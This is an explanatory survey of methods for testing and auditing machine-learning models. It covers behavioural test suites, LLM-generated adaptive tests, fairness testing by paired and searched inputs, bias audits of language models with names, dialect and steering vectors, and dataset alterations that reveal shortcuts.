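Sentences have no brightness or camera angle to adjust, so early work on text relied on people to write the tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) organised this work with a method called CheckList. The tester goes through a list of language abilities, such as handling negation, names or changes over time, and tries to write up to three types of test for each. The examples here are for sentiment analysis, in which a model labels text as positive, negative or neutral.

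**Minimum-functionality tests** are simple cases with known answers. The tester writes a template, such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", and a program fills it from word lists to produce sentences like "I didn't love the food". The model should classify all of these sentences as negative. Google's service failed 76.4 percent of its minimum-functionality tests on negation.

**Invariance tests** change an input in a way that shouldn't affect the model's answer. For example, the program replaces "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet asking an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba. The model fails if its answer changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1. Google's service failed on 20.8 percent of these place-name changes.

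**Directional tests** change the input in a way that should move the score in only one direction, if at all. The program adds "You are lame" to a tweet addressed to an airline, and the model fails if its sentiment score rises by more than 0.1. Google's service failed 34.6 percent of these tests.

Invariance and directional tests are forms of metamorphic testing, so they need no labels. Ribeiro and colleagues ran their tests on three commercial services in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020. The figures are now dated, but they show how badly commercial products could do on simple sentences.

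| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, such as "I despised that aircraft" | Minimum functionality | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% |
| "The food is not poor" | Minimum functionality | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | Minimum functionality | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
| Change a place name | Invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
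| Add a negative phrase | Directional | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

Test scores had given little indication of such problems. BERT, a research model, correctly classified 91.5 percent of the test sentences with a negation in its usual dataset, but it failed 84.8 percent of the tests that put the negation at the end of the sentence. A natural sentence with a "not" usually contains other clues to its sentiment, so a model can often classify it correctly without handling the negation.

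### Letting a language model propose the tests

Writing tests by hand is slow. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, in which a language model helps a person write them. The person starts with a few tests on a topic. The language model, GPT-3 in their experiments, receives about seven of them and writes dozens of similar ones. The program runs these on the classifier and shows the person those that failed or came closest to failing. The person keeps the valid ones, which go into the next prompt, so later suggestions are more likely to make the classifier fail.

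In the tests that one tester accepted, Microsoft's sentiment service gave negative sentences increasingly high probabilities of being positive. The probability was 0 for "This is not good", 0.28 for a sentence saying that the writer didn't think the pizza was any good, 0.6 for a similar one about escargot, and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

Ten people with experience in language technology found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Twenty-four people with no technical background found about ten times as many in a toxicity filter with AdaTest as with a tool that only showed them the filter's answer as they typed.

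*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced AdaVision, a tool that tests image models by retrieving existing pictures instead of generating inputs. The user types a description such as "stop sign", and AdaVision fetches matching pictures from a collection of five billion web images. The user marks the model's answer for each picture as a pass or a fail, or marks the picture as off-topic, and the next search favours pictures that resemble the failures. GPT-3 suggests further descriptions to try. In a study with 40 participants, people found nearly twice as many failures with these adaptive features as without them. They found that Google's object detector missed stop signs partly covered in snow, and that a leading ImageNet classifier tended to label kitchen countertops as "microwave".

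More recent systems remove the person from the loop. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, had one language model write questions for another. The questions have checkable answers, and the writer can search the web and run code to establish them. The program arranges the questions in a tree and decides after each one whether to try a new topic or write a variation on an earlier question. To choose between branches, it gives each the score

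(failures / tries) + β√(ln N / tries),

where N is the number of tries across all the branches and β sets how much to favour neglected ones. Suppose one branch has produced 6 failures in 10 tries and another has produced 1 in 2. With β = 0.5, the first scores 0.85 and the second 1.06, so the program explores the second, although its failure rate so far is lower.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, got 80 percent of the questions wrong on average, with 100 questions for each of five starting benchmarks. Producing a test that the model is likely to fail cost less than ten cents on average.

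### Failures that nobody thought to look for

A test suite covers only the cases its writers, human or machine, include. All three commercial services passed CheckList's simple fairness tests, correctly rating sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that passing these tests didn't show the services were fair. Ribeiro and Lundberg later gave AdaTest similar tests as a starting point, and one round of its suggestions revealed that Microsoft's service rated "I am a racial minority" as negative.

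AdaTest's developers tested and retrained a model that detects duplicate questions, working through six concepts until new failures became hard to find. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) then used another tool, CoDev, and quickly found about five more kinds of error within each concept. Difficulty finding new failures may therefore only mean that the tester has run out of ideas.

Structure can help people think of more failures to test for. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 participants two hours to test a model. Those without guidance found an average of 2.2 problems they considered worth fixing, compared with 5.5 for those given CheckList's list of abilities and 6.2 for those also given templates. ProbeLLM encourages variety more directly, by showing the question writer examples of the topics already covered and asking for something different.

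Planted faults can be used to measure what a search misses. Shu and colleagues used one in their experiment with the can. *AdaT²* (2026), a paper on testing customer-service agents, reports how many planted policy faults each test suite detects. The resulting detection rate covers only faults that someone thought to plant, and natural faults may be harder to find.

### Unrealistic inputs and wrong answers

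A model can fail a generated test because the test itself is wrong. For example, AdaTest's language model generated a test that said "I'm tired of being silenced" should not count as negative, which is plainly wrong. Ribeiro and Lundberg accept that many generated tests will be invalid and rely on the person using the tool to reject them, which works as long as that person can judge them. When their participants wrote political comments to test the toxicity filter, other raters accepted the tests about twice as often if the writer shared the political outlook expressed in the comments. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a later version of the tool that lets people answer "Not sure".

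AdaVision retrieves real photographs, which avoids artificial-looking inputs, and its users could also discard pictures that were unrealistic for the intended application. But Gao and colleagues caution that the web may be a poor source of images for specialised fields such as medicine, so an auditor of X-ray software would need a different one.

Fully automatic systems depend on the writer's answers being right. Human reviewers of ProbeLLM's tests judged 93.6 percent of the reference answers correct, so if the reviewed tests were typical, about 6 in every 100 had a wrong answer. Wrong answers can cause false alarms, and as with altered inputs, these can make up a larger share of a better model's failures. Llama 3.1 8B failed 80 of every 100 tests, so wrong answers could account for at most about 8 percent of its failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 failed 29 percent in one run, so they could account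 for more than a fifth of its failures.

### Failure rates and error rates

The testers in these experiments chose cases for their difficulty, so the failure rates don't measure how often the model errs in actual use. Ribeiro and colleagues say they published a selection of tests with high failure rates. A template also gives equal weight to every sentence it can produce, however rarely anyone would write it.

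With adaptive testing, the failure rate also depends on the tester. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 29 percent to 32 percent when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, and to 46 percent when Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote them. Huang and colleagues interpret the higher rates with Llama as a sign that it exposes more severe weaknesses. But Llama is the weaker model, so its reference answers may contain more mistakes, which could produce the same pattern. None of the three figures estimates how often GPT-5.2 gives wrong answers to its users.

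Gao and colleagues came closer to a usable failure rate by separating the search from the measurement. They took 30 descriptions of failures that testers had found in the ImageNet classifier, such as "banana on kitchen countertop", and collected 50 pictures for each that the testers had not seen. The classifier failed on 28.47 percent of these pictures, compared with 1.33 percent of pictures retrieved with a plain description such as "a photo of a banana". The high rate on new pictures shows that the descriptions identify real weaknesses, not just individual pictures on which the classifier happened to fail.

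That figure is an error rate only for pictures that fit the descriptions. To find how much these pictures add to the overall error rate, an auditor must multiply the figure by the pictures' share of the inputs users submit. Failures on them would add about 0.28 percentage points if they made up 1 percent of inputs, and about 2.8 points if they made up 10 percent. An auditor with only query access can measure the failure rate but needs records from the deployed system to know the share.

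## Experiments that change only a person's protected attribute

An auditor can test a lending model for discrimination without knowing which applicants deserve loans. They submit an application, change the applicant's recorded sex or race, submit it again and compare the two decisions. If the decisions differ, the protected attribute affected the outcome, because nothing else changed. This is a form of metamorphic testing, and it applies to software the matched-résumé method used to test employers.

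### Paired tests and group comparisons

In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) say that a program shows causal discrimination if changing only a person's protected attribute changes its output. By their definition, a program is fair if this happens for no input. They measure how much a program discriminates by the share of inputs for which it does happen.

The more common measure compares average outcomes between groups, and it can miss discrimination that a paired test finds. In one of their examples, a program gives loans to a random 30 percent of purple applicants and to the 30 percent of green applicants with the most savings. Both groups get loans at the same rate, yet a green applicant with enough savings to get a loan would be denied 70 percent of the time if the form said "purple".

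A paired test can miss group differences that arise through other attributes. A program that uses only income and savings passes every paired test on age, but it gives more loans to older applicants wherever older people earn and save more.

Galhotra and colleagues built Themis, a tool that generates random inputs and tries every value of the protected attribute on each. They tested 20 systems, 12 of them from earlier work on avoiding discrimination. Some techniques meant to remove discrimination failed badly, in the worst case discriminating on 98 percent of the inputs in one part of the input space.

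### Individual fairness

A paired test compares two people who are identical on paper except in one respect. Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2011, also covers people who are merely similar, and requires that they get similar decisions. Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, write the condition as

d_y(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ L · dₓ(x₁, x₂) for all x₁ and x₂,

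where dₓ is the distance between two people, d_y is the distance between the decisions they get, and L limits how quickly decisions may change from one person to the next. If dₓ ignores sex, two applicants who differ only in sex are at distance 0, so they must get exactly the same decision. The paired test checks this special case.

The result depends heavily on dₓ, the measure of how much applicants differ. A model that treats two neighbourhoods differently can be fair under a measure that counts postcode as a real difference between applicants, but unfair under one that ignores it. An expert can choose the measure or an algorithm can learn one from data, but querying the model cannot show which differences between people ought to matter.

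### Searching near known cases

Discriminatory inputs can be rare, and the space to search is large. The datasets in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 quadrillion distinct records. Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, reasoned that most models give similar outputs for similar inputs, so a discriminatory input probably has discriminatory neighbours. Their tool, Aequitas, works as follows:

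1. Draw a record at random from all possible records.
2. Query the model with every value of the protected attribute. If the outputs differ by more than a chosen threshold, save the record as a discriminatory input.
3. After many draws, return to each saved record and move one unprotected feature a single step up or down, for instance by changing an age from 40 to 41.
4. Test the new record as in step 2, then take another step from there.
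5. Favour the features and directions that have produced discriminatory inputs so far.

They trained six classifiers on about 32,000 US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with gender as the protected attribute. The table gives the percentage of generated inputs that were discriminatory and a separate estimate for the whole input space, which they made by repeated random sampling. An SVM, or support vector machine, separates two classes with a boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side.

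| Classifier | Whole input space (estimate) | Random testing | Aequitas |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM designed to be fair | 3.86% | 3.45% | 70.32% |
| Ordinary SVM | 0.33% | 0.18% | 1.22% |
| Neural network | 0.39% | 0.35% | 2.90% |
| Random forest | 8.84% | 8.34% | 34.98% |
| Decision tree | 0.48% | 0.49% | 6.65% |
| Ensemble | 7.73% | 8.23% | 37.90% |

Directed search raised the yield by a factor of 4 to 20. The 3.86 percent estimate is the better guide to how often the "fair" SVM discriminates, although it also counts combinations of field values that no applicant has. The estimate is still about twelve times the ordinary SVM's.

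Raw counts of discriminatory inputs are even less informative, because a tiny fraction of a large enough input space is still an enormous number of inputs. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes a tool that maps all the discriminatory regions of a model built from decision trees. On one credit model with a very high fairness measure (0.9996), the tool produced 999,987 discriminatory inputs in 32 seconds. The best rival search found at most 1,930 in an hour.

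### Working within a query limit

Aequitas generated between 100,000 and 545,000 inputs per classifier in its most directed mode. An online service might charge for that many queries or block them. In *Black-Box Fairness Testing with Shadow Models*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues set a limit of 50,000 queries and assumed that the service returns only labels. Their method, BREAM, uses some of these queries to train a shadow model, a small network that imitates the audited classifier and whose gradients the auditor can compute.

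BREAM starts with 500 random records and adds more near them so that its shadow model imitates the real model more closely. It then uses the shadow model's gradients to move records towards the decision boundary, where changing the protected attribute is more likely to change the decision. Once it finds a discriminatory pair, it alters the features that seem to matter least to the decision, so that the two records will probably keep their different labels. It counts a pair as discriminatory only if the real model labels the two records differently.

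BREAM also uses the fact that discriminatory inputs are unevenly spread. When Jiang and colleagues divided random census records into four clusters, the share that were discriminatory by gender ranged from 0.5 to 4.5 percent. BREAM therefore clusters the records each time the number of labelled records doubles, trains a separate shadow model for each cluster, and focuses its search on the clusters where it has found the most discriminatory inputs.

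The table shows how many discriminatory inputs each method found within 50,000 queries. ADF is a white-box method that uses the real model's gradients.

| Dataset and attribute | Aequitas | BREAM | ADF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, gender | 1,362 | 17,357 | 16,576 |
| Census, race | 1,307 | 11,981 | 11,345 |
| Bank marketing, age | 932 | 8,022 | 8,637 |
| Credit, sex | 1,304 | 15,531 | 16,653 |

Across the six combinations that Jiang and colleagues tried, BREAM found on average 9.3 times as many discriminatory inputs as Aequitas and 99 percent as many as ADF. The targets were six-layer networks working on tables with 13 to 20 columns, and such networks are fairly easy to imitate. Jiang and colleagues warn that the method doesn't yet handle other kinds of data and could be less effective against a service with defences against copying.

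### A confidence interval for unfairness

Search tools of this kind typically show that discriminatory inputs exist but don't measure the statistical significance of gaps between groups, as *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) points out. Maity and colleagues provide a significance test for individual fairness. For each person in a sample, they measure how much worse the model can do on someone similar.

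For each person with features x and true label y, they start at x and follow the gradient of

ℓ(f(x′), y) − λ dₓ(x′, x)²

for a fixed number of steps. The search looks for a counterpart x′ on whom the model has a high loss ℓ, and λ sets the penalty for moving to someone whom the measure dₓ counts as different. If Φ(x, y) is the point where the search stops, the quantity of interest is

E[ ℓ(f(Φ(x, y)), y) / ℓ(f(x), y) ].

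A value of 1 means that the search found nobody whom the model treats worse, and a value of 2 means that the loss doubles on average. With n people, a mean ratio Sₙ and a standard deviation Vₙ, the approximate 95 percent confidence interval is Sₙ ± 1.96 Vₙ/√n. To test for unfairness, the auditor computes

Tₙ = Sₙ − 1.645 Vₙ/√n

and rejects the hypothesis that the model is fair if Tₙ is above 1.25. Maity and colleagues took this threshold from the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Applying it to losses is their own adaptation.

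Suppose the mean ratio is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 1.6. With 100 people, Tₙ is 1.14 and the auditor can't reject fairness, but with 1,000 people, Tₙ is 1.32 and the auditor can reject it.

Their case study predicted income from census data. They left gender and race out of the model's inputs, so an ordinary paired test would have had no protected attribute to change. Instead, they trained two simple models to predict gender and race from the other features, then defined a distance between people that ignores differences along the directions those models used. Two people can then count as similar even if they differ in features that act as proxies for gender or race. They repeated the experiment ten times with four models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else.

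| Model | Balanced accuracy | Average Tₙ | Fairness rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 81.7% | 3.68 | 10 of 10 |
| Gender and race directions removed from the data | 82.5% | 1.66 | 9 of 10 |
| Trained for group fairness | 80.0% | 5.71 | 10 of 10 |
| Trained for individual fairness | 76.5% | 1.02 | 0 of 10 |

Training for group fairness almost eliminated the average gap in error rates between men and women but made this measure worse. Maity and colleagues suspect that such methods balance the averages by treating similar people in different groups differently. That might also explain the poor result for the "fair" SVM.

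The last row is less impressive than it looks because the developers trained that model with a distance built in the same way as the auditor's, so the developers and the auditor already agreed about who counts as similar. When Maity and colleagues tilted the distance by 5 to 10 degrees from the correct one in a simulation, the test began to reject some fair models.

Like any search, this one can miss cases, so a model that passes could still be unfair. The method also needs gradients, so an outside auditor with only query access can't use it as it stands.

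### What one changed field leaves out

A paired test that changes only ethnicity shows no difference if the model never reads that field, even when the model uses neighbourhood as a proxy for it. Tests on text can miss proxies too. According to *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), most hiring audits of language models vary the applicant's name, which an employer can easily redact, while subtler sociocultural markers can remain in an anonymised résumé. Measuring how much a model relies on proxies requires a different experiment, such as removing them from a whole dataset.

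Changing one field, like shuffling a column, can create a person who couldn't exist. If a census record lists "male" and "husband", changing only the sex gives a female husband. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) describes a procedure that flips the protected attribute and updates the fields that depend on it.

An auditor who changes a person's gender in a record must also decide which other fields to change. "Husband" should become "wife", but it's much less clear whether a man's female counterpart should have the same uninterrupted career. If the auditor keeps the career the same, the test measures how the model treats a man and a woman with equal records. If they adjust it, the test also includes the effects of whatever caused men's and women's records to differ.

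A changed decision supports a narrow causal claim, that the value in the changed field affected this output. It doesn't show what would have happened to the applicant had she been a man, since her education, job and savings might also have been different.

### Stated gender and gendered names

A prompt to a language model often has no field for sex or race, so the auditor has to signal the attribute in words. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, found that the choice of words can change the result. They gave language models 1,000 applicant profiles from a German credit dataset and recorded the probability of the answer "Bad" for credit risk. In one version they stated the applicant's gender, and in another they gave a first name instead.

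They also ran a white-box test, leaving gender out of the prompt and shifting the model's activations along a direction associated with gender, called a steering vector. The table gives the score for women minus the score for men in percentage points, so a negative number means the model favoured women. The steering column gives the change per unit of steering strength, so it isn't quite on the same scale.

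| Model | Stated gender | Names given to one sex only | Names at least 90% one sex | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −1.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −1.02 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.03 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −0.44 | −3.66 |

An auditor who only stated the gender would have found almost no bias in Llama. Names used for only one sex produced a gap six times as large, close to the steering result. For Fin-Llama3, a version adapted to finance, the direction reversed. In Qwen, by contrast, names had a slightly smaller effect than stated gender.

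Cyberey and colleagues conclude that steering detects a real risk that the stated-gender test missed. The results with names support this, but the large gaps depend on names given to only one sex. When the set also included names for which up to 10 percent of bearers were of the other sex, Llama's gap fell from 4.26 points to 1.26, even though those names still clearly signal gender. Names given to only one sex may be rarer, or more common in particular communities, and the model could be responding partly to that.

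### Racial bias in opposite directions

In their judicial task, Cyberey and colleagues gave the models one piece of evidence, a sentence spoken by the defendant, and asked for a verdict. They used 500 pairs of sentences, each with one version in African American English and one in the English most white Americans speak. In a second version of the test, they stated the speaker's race. The table shows the conviction rate for black defendants minus the rate for white defendants, in percentage points.

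| Model | Dialect | Stated race | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | +3.21 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | +6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | +2.25 |
| Saul 7B | +2.91 | −14.70 | +19.66 |

Saul, a model trained on legal texts, convicted speakers of African American English slightly more often but defendants described as black much less often. On a second question, whether to sentence defendants to life imprisonment or death, the two black-box tests showed gaps in opposite directions for all four models, though no gap exceeded 1.7 points.

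Steering towards "black" raised convictions in every model, while stating the race had the opposite effect. This doesn't show that steering is the correct measure, because a second steering vector, built from different texts, gave Saul a score of 4.62 instead of 19.66, and a real defendant's words may never put the model in the state that steering creates. The stated-race results probably occur because developers train these models to be careful with protected attributes, so an explicit label can prompt a guarded answer. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) raises this possibility as a reason to test names as well.

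The disagreement also appears in larger models. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or a plain statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured. An auditor using only one signal would have contradicted the majority of signals 32 percent of the time for race and 23 percent for gender.

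Part of the explanation is that the models often don't infer race from the signal. GPT-5.2 identified a user as Black in 99 percent of cases when the prompt included the user's race, but in only 9 to 36 percent when it gave a typically Black name. The smallest model, OLMo2, never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than the other models' advice, so it must have been reacting to the wording itself.

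### Separating the parts of a signal

Names carry information about education, income and citizenship as well as race. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) deliberately combined several signals, as real résumés do, and then tried to separate them. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, keeping work history, education and skills the same, and asked five language models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent, whether it was prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert.

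But the male versions also described the applicant in more assertive language, such as "technical lead" where the female version had "people manager". In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The assertive wording raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in four of the eight. Where that effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The rest came from the wording, which an employer might reasonably read as information about the job.

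### Differences with no cause

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Young and Matthews cite a study in which a clinical agent chose a different action in 8.7 percent of repeated runs, and in 17.9 percent of those that tested caution with controlled drugs. If changing a patient's race flips 9 percent of an agent's decisions and repeating the same prompt flips the same share, the flips are not evidence of bias. The auditor needs to measure this noise first and check whether the changed decisions consistently favour one group.

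Young and Matthews did both in an audit of pain treatment. Across 24 configurations of 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons between patients remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The evidence against gaps between patients was strong for pain ratings but weaker for opioids, where one experiment couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient. The share of responses giving the same white male patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6 to 93 percent across models.

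Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, also found no significant differences when they changed only the names on job applications, loan requests and emergency cases. They tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. To check that their method could detect bias, they added artificial bias to the emergency rankings. The method recovered a large artificial gap almost exactly, but couldn't reliably detect gaps as small as the ones in dispute.

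When Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model four identical applications under different names, it ranked them all equal every time. It did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties can't be used to judge how the model treats race. In 89 percent of cases, the models said afterwards, when asked what such a request was for, that it was a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality and rotated the names so that each group appeared equally often with strong and weak applications.

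A comparison can give a false result if the names aren't balanced across applications. In a smaller experiment with reworded instructions, applicants with Black names seemed to fare 0.32 points worse, but the Black and white names happened to be on different applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the names on the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

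## Experiments that alter the dataset to see what the model relies on

A paired test on individuals can miss a model that doesn't take the protected attribute as an input but uses a proxy for it. To detect that kind of reliance, an auditor can remove one property, such as information about race or the background of a photograph, from every test case, then run the model on both versions of the test set and compare its accuracy. The model and the labels stay the same, so the alteration must have caused any difference. However, the intended property may not be the cause, because most alterations change other things as well.

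### Obscuring a feature and its proxies

The usual way to remove a feature from a table is to shuffle its column. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, point out that this measures only direct influence, the effect of the column itself, and misses influence through proxies. In redlining, for example, lenders left race out of their decisions but used postcodes instead. Shuffling race and postcode together removes that proxy, but it also destroys any other information the postcode holds about a loan, and other columns may still carry information about race.

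Adler and colleagues instead alter the other columns just enough that nobody could use them to work out the feature. They measure this with the balanced error rate of a function g that tries to predict which of K groups each person belongs to:

BER(g) = (1/K) Σₖ P(g(x) ≠ k | the person is in group k).

Because the error rate is averaged over groups, g can't score well by always predicting the largest group. An altered dataset is ε-obscure with respect to a feature if every possible g has a balanced error rate above ε. With two groups, random guessing gives a balanced error rate of 0.5, so an ε close to 0.5 means the remaining columns are almost useless for telling the groups apart.

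The indirect influence of feature i on a model f is then

II(i) = acc(X, Y, f) − acc(X₋ᵢ, Y, f),

where X is the original data, Y the labels, and X₋ᵢ the data with feature i obscured. The auditor doesn't retrain f and needs only its outputs.

To obscure a feature such as race, the auditor treats each numerical column as follows:

1. Split the people into groups by race and sort each group's values.
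2. At each rank, such as the lowest tenth, take the median of the groups' values. These medians form the median distribution, F_A⁻¹(u) = medianₓ Fₓ⁻¹(u), where Fₓ⁻¹(u) is the value at rank u in group x.
3. Give each person the median value for their rank within their own group.

All groups now have the same distribution in that column, and everyone keeps their rank within their group. Earlier work proved that the median distribution achieves this with the least total change to the values. For categorical columns, the method uses each category's median share and moves as few people as possible. If the feature to remove is numeric, such as age, the auditor first sorts its values into bins and treats each bin as a group.

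The method handles one column at a time, so it can't guarantee that it removes all information about group membership. For example, income and debt might each have the same distribution in both groups but rise together in only one, and a model could still use that pattern.

### A worked example

Suppose a lender's model approves anyone with an income above 45 (in thousands), and its decisions match the labels for all six applicants. Incomes are 20, 30 and 40 in group A, and 40, 50 and 60 in group B. Each income is then replaced with the median of the two groups' incomes at the same rank. The median of two values is their midpoint, so the modified incomes in both groups are 30, 40 and 50.

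| Applicant | Income | Label | Obscured income | New decision | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 20 | Reject | 30 | Reject | Yes |
| A2 | 30 | Reject | 40 | Reject | Yes |
| A3 | 40 | Reject | 50 | Approve | No |
| B1 | 40 | Reject | 30 | Reject | Yes |
| B2 | 50 | Approve | 40 | Reject | No |
| B3 | 60 | Approve | 50 | Approve | Yes |

Accuracy falls from 6/6 to 4/6, so the influence of group membership is one third. Shuffling the group column would have given zero influence, because the model uses only income.

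Influence measures how much of the model's accuracy depends on information that also separates the groups, so a value of one third doesn't establish that the lender discriminates. The groups differ in income, but income may be a good reason to approve someone if the labels record who would repay. People still have to decide whether the model should use such information.

### Indirect influence in real datasets

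Adler and colleagues first tested the method on made-up data in which column B was twice column A and column C was the negative of A. A decision tree trained on this data used only column A. Shuffling B or C changed none of the tree's decisions, but obscuring either one changed 47 percent of them, almost as many as obscuring A, which changed 50 percent. Obscuring a column of random numbers changed 4 percent, which gives a rough idea of the method's noise.

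They then audited a decision tree that predicts from US census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. The table gives the share of decisions that stayed the same after each alteration. The shuffling results come from an earlier tool by Henelius and colleagues.

| Feature | After shuffling | After obscuring |
|---|---|---|
| Education, in words | 98% | 65% |
| Education, as a number | 92% | 65% |
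| Relationship | 99% | 84% |
| Marital status | 87% | 82% |
| Sex | 100% | 87% |
| Race | 100% | 92% |
| Capital gain | 94% | 56% |

The two education columns hold the same information, so they should have the same influence, and obscuring measures the same influence for both. An auditor who only shuffled columns would conclude that sex played no part in the decisions, even though obscuring sex changed 13 percent of them.

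The result for capital gain is harder to believe. Obscuring it changed 44 percent of decisions, even though shuffling it changed only 6 percent and other columns predict it poorly, with a correlation of about 0.2. This may be because the median counts every group equally, whatever its size. If most people have no capital gain and the others fall into several small, wealthy groups, the method will make most people's records look like those of the wealthy.

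On data about 38,624 released prisoners, the features' influence ranked similarly across three different models. Prior arrests, age at release and time served had the most influence on predictions of rearrest, and sex was among the four features with the least. On a German credit dataset, the rankings by lost accuracy were erratic, probably because the models were poor to begin with. Adler and colleagues got a steadier ranking by counting changed decisions instead. This count also includes changes that don't affect accuracy because an alteration corrects as many errors as it causes.

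### Replacing the background of a photograph

An auditor can test whether an image classifier relies on the background by cutting out the object and changing what surrounds it. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this in *Noise or Signal*, using ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect. They made several versions of the same test set and ran standard classifiers on each. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy after training on all of ImageNet and after training only on pictures from the nine classes. Random guessing would give 11 percent.

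| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Xiao and colleagues measure reliance on the background by the gap between the second and third rows, which is 6.0 points for the first model and 14.3 for the second. The two models score almost the same on the original photographs, so the test score does not show this difference. Training on more pictures or on finer classes explained little of the difference.

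For 87.5 percent of the objects, a search for the worst background found at least one that made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. The background from one insect photo made a classifier answer "insect" for up to 52 percent of the other objects pasted onto it. As with other worst-case searches, these figures don't indicate how often such combinations occur in ordinary photographs.

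Xiao and colleagues also estimate that a classifier needs the background to get about 35 percent of images right. They count images that the classifier recognised originally but got wrong when the object was pasted onto a random background. This estimate is probably too high, because a random background can mislead the classifier as well as remove a helpful cue, and pasting alone causes some errors.

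People also use context when an object is blurred or partly hidden, so using the background isn't always a fault. Among the models that Xiao and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones were better at classifying images from the background alone, but they were also less easily misled by a wrong background. If that trend has continued, current classifiers should show smaller gaps than the 2020 models did.

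### Deleting part of the input

Some tasks should be impossible when part of the input is missing. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false, or does neither. Without the premise, a model should do little better than guess.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right 67 percent of the time on the SNLI dataset, where always giving the most common answer scores 34 percent. It scored about 53 percent on MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, where always giving the most common answer scores 35 percent.

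The cues came from how crowd workers wrote the sentences. Each worker saw a premise and had to write one hypothesis of each kind, and many used the same tricks. They often contradicted a premise by negating it, so words such as "nobody" and "never" came to signal a contradiction. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, for example, one worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Workers often made true hypotheses by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", and open ones by adding a reason or purpose. Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (words and punctuation marks) were open.

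The problem extends beyond these two datasets. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues found that models given only the hypothesis did better than always choosing the most common answer on six of ten datasets.

Training a new classifier on the hypotheses alone audits the dataset. It shows that a shortcut exists, but other models trained on the same data may not use that shortcut. To check whether they do, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into easy cases, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard cases, which it got wrong. They then tested three leading models that read both sentences. The best of them scored 86.5 percent on the full SNLI test set, 93.4 percent on the easy cases and 72.7 percent on the hard ones.

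That model must have used the premise, because one that relied on exactly the same cues as the simple classifier would have scored zero on the hard cases. But the 20-point gap isn't a precise measure of reliance on shortcuts, since the hard cases may also be more ambiguous. Developers also can't simply delete the easy cases and train on the rest. If they remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word will appear mostly in the other two classes and become a new shortcut.

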